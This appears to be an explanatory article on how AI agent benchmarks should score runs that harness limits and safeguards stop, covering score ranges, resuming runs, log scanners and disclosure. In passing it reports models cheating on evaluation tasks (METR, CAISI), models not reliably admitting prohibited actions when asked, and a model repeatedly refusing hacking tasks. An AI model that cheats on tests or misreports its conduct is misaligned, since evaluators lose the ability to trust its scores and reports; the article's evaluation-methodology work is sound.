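Confusing how a run ended with why it failed can produce meaningless results. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) tests tool-using agents under fixed budgets. Of its 20,408 graded runs, 3,725 failed. Harness limits ended 91.5% of the failed runs (78.7% excluding runs stopped as infeasible), and only 5.5% reached a wrong conclusion. The benchmark also labelled 849 failures as tool "selection" problems, but the agent had made no tool call in any of them, and in 838 the model's reply had hit its length cap. The label came from the order in which the grading code ran its checks.

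The result also needs its own field, separate from whether the run hit a limit. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a software-engineering benchmark, grades the patch an agent has when it reaches 210 minutes or 350 steps, and counts the run as an ordinary pass if the patch passes. Its 42 limit failures (2.4% of attempts) therefore exclude runs that hit a limit but passed. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of context compression, also classifies successes first, and its authors had to infer some of the time-outs afterwards.

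Benchmarks also differ in how they score stopped runs. *EffGen* (2026) marks a task as failed after five minutes, while *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) gives an agent credit for progress made before the stop.

### From one score to a range

In an invented evaluation, an agent attempts 200 tasks once each. It solves 110 and fails 60 in the ordinary way, and safeguards stop the other 30 before it finishes. With $S$ successes, $K$ stopped runs and $N$ runs in total, the score without the stops must lie between

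$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{110}{200} = 55\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{S+K}{N} = \frac{140}{200} = 70\%$$

The lower figure counts every stopped run as a failure, and the upper one assumes that all 30 would have succeeded.

Dropping the 30 stopped runs gives 110/170 = 64.7%, but this score is biased if the safeguards stop hard tasks more often than easy ones. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent solves 80 easy tasks and 30 hard ones, and the safeguards stop 5 easy runs and 25 hard ones. Among finished runs, the agent solves 80/95 = 84.2% of the easy tasks and 30/75 = 40% of the hard ones. If the stopped runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the finished runs in their group, the score on the full set would be the average of the two rates, 62.1%. Dropping the stopped runs adds 2.6 points because it leaves fewer hard tasks in the sample.

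A better method is to restore each stopped run from its saved copy, loosen the limits and let the agent continue. If 9 of the 30 runs then succeed, the score is 119/200 = 59.5%. This works less well if the harness showed the agent its budget, because an agent with a larger budget might have planned differently from the start.

The range of 55% to 70% accounts only for forced stops. Truncation may also have caused some of the 60 ordinary failures, and some of the 110 successes may have depended on reminders. Chance adds a margin of error of about 7 points either way to a score of 59.5% on 200 tasks.

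### Restarts and reversed rankings

A restart is easier than a resumption because it needs no saved state. But like a rerun after a crash, it gives the agent an extra attempt, which can raise the score even if the safeguard did no harm. Suppose 12 of the 30 stopped runs succeed after a restart, for a score of 61%. If the 60 ordinary failures had also been restarted and 12 of them had succeeded, the score would have been 67%. An evaluator who can't resume runs should run all 200 tasks again with looser limits and report the result as a separate score.

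Unequal stop rates can also reverse a ranking. The table compares the agent's model, A, with an invented model B that safeguards rarely stop.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved / failed / stopped | 110 / 60 / 30 | 114 / 82 / 4 |
| Stopped runs count as failures | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Stopped runs dropped | 64.7% | 58.2% |
| Stopped runs resumed | 59.5% (9 succeed) | 57.5% (1 succeeds) |
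| Possible range | 55–70% | 57–59% |

B leads under the usual scoring rule, and A leads after the runs are resumed. B's whole range lies inside A's, so the original runs could not have shown which one scores higher.

METR (2026) faced the same kind of choice when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this time about runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures, METR's standard method, gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Dropping them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement.

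### Changing one setting

Reminders and truncation act while a run continues, so resuming stopped runs doesn't measure their effect. The evaluator has to run the same tasks with and without each safeguard, keeping everything else the same.

The useful data are the tasks where the two results differ. If the agent solves 9 of 200 tasks only with the loop detector off and 3 only with it on, its score is 3 percentage points higher with the detector off. If the detector had no effect, a split at least that uneven among those 12 tasks would still occur about 15% of the time, so the evaluator needs more tasks or several runs of each.

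Evaluators can reduce the noise by branching runs. A detector can't affect a run before it first fires, so the evaluator can save the run at that moment and continue it twice, once with the detector's response and once without. Runs in which the detector never fires don't need a second version. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues branched their water-chemistry runs this way to compare file and inline delivery.

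Changing only one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings. For example, a loop detector can cancel the benefit of a higher token limit. It therefore makes sense to add one condition with every safeguard loosened.

Testing a limit at several values is more informative than testing it at two. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the normal time on Terminal-Bench. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Extra time closed most of that gap and reduced the gap for GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5, so Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower rather than less capable.

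Time-outs made up more than half of the failed runs at the normal limit. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, although the harnesses ran different sets of models. The curve shows how many tasks were lost to the limit, but these shares don't, because some of the agents that timed out would have failed anyway. At the longest limit there were few time-outs, except with the small Qwen models, so most of the remaining failures had some other cause.

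Buchanan and colleagues also propose that any limit should give a known correct solution and its tests at least 1.5 times the resources they need. This minimum removes impossible tasks, but an agent also needs resources to explore, so a limit that meets it can still cut off good work.

### Finding affected runs in the logs

A script can count forced stops, but someone has to read the transcript to judge whether the agent was still making progress when the harness stopped it. A large evaluation produces more text than anyone can read.

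*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines the practices of UK AISI, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and others. It advises evaluators to read some logs before automating anything, including logs from runs that hit token limits, met tool errors or came close to a message limit. A few turns on either side of an event are often more useful than the whole log. In the invented example, an evaluator can read all 30 forced stops. For the 60 ordinary failures, a random sample of 20 has a 92% chance of including at least one case of a problem that affects a tenth of them.

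The next step is a *scanner*, an automatic check that runs over every log. Simple text searches find standard error messages such as "command not found". When the wording is less predictable, the scanner is a language model given a rubric that defines each label with examples. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking it to explain its decision before choosing a label and to cite the messages it relied on, since scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the log. An "other" category helps catch problems nobody expected.

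People then label a validation set without seeing the scanner's answers. The set has to include runs the scanner did not flag, because recall can't be measured without them. In the guide's worked example, a scanner for refusals reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 on 400 samples. But refusals are fairly obvious, and one researcher supplied the labels. The team also revised the rubric after looking at the errors and checked it again on the same set, which can inflate the score, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend a held-out set.

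Judges' labels need validation even when two judges agree. Buchanan and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex look for defective benchmark tasks, and the two agreed well on the type of defect ($\kappa$ = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the maintainers ultimately repaired only 57.1% of the tasks that the workflow flagged.

Multiplying a scanner's count by its precision and dividing by its recall corrects for its measured error rates. Suppose a scanner attributes 12 of the 60 ordinary failures to truncated output, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%. The best estimate is 12 × 0.75 / 0.9 = 10 failures, which would raise the upper end of the range from 70% to 75%. Kirgis and colleagues advise first comparing how common a label is in failed and successful runs. If a supposed cause of failure is more common in successful runs, the rubric may be wrong.

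### What the UK and US institutes found

UK AISI reviewed 6,390 logs from nine models on 71 hacking tasks. Runs ended when the agent submitted the right answer, overflowed its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Roughly 30% of the attempts by one model, labelled B4, formed an odd cluster of logs about 800 messages long. In these logs, 95% of B4's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually sent through the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

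These runs would have counted in the pass rate as failures to solve the task, even though the model had refused to try. A loop detector would have saved most of the tokens without changing the score. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

Another model got stuck repeating tool calls, and three older models often stopped calling tools and asked the user for help. This early review used language models to scan only a subset of tasks. UK AISI accepted the resulting labels as accurate and did not test which problems a different prompt or harness would have fixed.

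CAISI (2025) built a similar tool to look for cheating. Three models read each log with a rubric, the original score and the intended solution, then rate their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. CAISI counts cases whose average confidence is at least 5. Supplying the intended solution made the reviews more reliable. CAISI found that cheating had produced a successful answer in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The true rates may be higher because the reviewers can miss cases.

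*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that UK AISI still reviews logs by hand for all the capability results it publishes. When UK AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models didn't reliably admit it. Evaluators should be similarly wary of an agent's own account of why it failed.

### METR's 2024 guidance

Before these tools existed, METR had proposed a way to handle fixable failures. Its 2024 guidelines on *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, sort failures into three groups:

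- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples are a wrong time limit or a bug that cuts off the task instructions.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Truncation belongs here, because too much hides information and too little fills the context.

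In practice, a loop could be repetitive behaviour, which can count as spurious, or sticking with an unpromising strategy for too long, which is a tradeoff.

For a spurious failure, METR let the evaluator fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. In the invented example, counting all 30 stopped runs as successes gives a score of 70% and continuing them gives 59.5%, while rerunning them gives the agent an extra attempt. METR also treated a drop in the score after exclusions and reruns as a warning sign. METR deliberately favoured high scores, which suits a test meant to avoid underestimating a dangerous model but not a comparison between two products. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

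UK AISI has since published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, and the guide by Dubois and colleagues has made log review more systematic. METR went further than its old rule in one respect in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the score under each treatment of the disputed runs.

### What to disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven parts: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. It covers time-outs, step limits, retry rules and context compression. But the example card for their own full harness lists "anomaly detection" without the number of repeats that triggers it, so another team couldn't reproduce the loop detector from the card. The card also describes settings without reporting how often they made a difference, which readers need to know.

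*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) adds changes made *during* a run, which would cover a harness that switches to a stronger model when it detects a loop. Combining these proposals with the problems above gives the following list:

- The versions of the model, harness, benchmark and grader.
- Every limit, how the harness counts it, and whether the agent knew about it.
- The loop detector's rule, threshold and response.
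- The output cap, the part of the output that the harness keeps, and the rules for clearing or summarising history.
- The errors that trigger a retry, the number of attempts, and any reruns of whole tasks.
- For each model, the number of runs in which each safeguard fired and the number it ended.
- The scoring rule for stopped runs, with the resulting range.
- The cost, and the logs themselves.

Some papers already report some of this information. *PAST-Bench* (2026) lists the stopping and retry rules for each harness it compares, including a limit of 1,200 seconds per step for one harness and 300 for others. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that 19 runs reached the time limit and that 12 stopped after the provider's cybersecurity filter had used up all ten recovery attempts.

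Logs may contain test answers, trade secrets or private data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive text and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

### Cost and the lack of a neutral harness

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) puts the cost of running such benchmarks at thousands of dollars per model, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid extra runs. Cost was also the item the twelve papers reported worst. Costs vary a lot. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list $215.79 for their grid of three models and three harnesses on 100 coding tasks.

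Recording events and publishing the simple range require no extra runs. Resuming 30 stopped runs takes far less compute than repeating 200, and an evaluator can resume a random sample if resuming all 30 is too much. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation where the estimates are already precise enough and uses the remaining runs where they aren't. Full on-off comparisons are harder to justify for every safeguard, and make most sense for one that activates often, or much more often for one model than for another.

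The other objection is that no harness is neutral, so there is no true score for the safeguards to distort. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that any standard harness will suit some models better than others. They accept comparisons that run every model in one disclosed harness, or that run at least two models in each of at least two harnesses. The first kind shows which model does better in that harness, and the second shows whether the ranking depends on the harness.

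A grid needs enough runs to answer that question. In their grid, two models swapped order in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a half-point gap, which is one run in 200.
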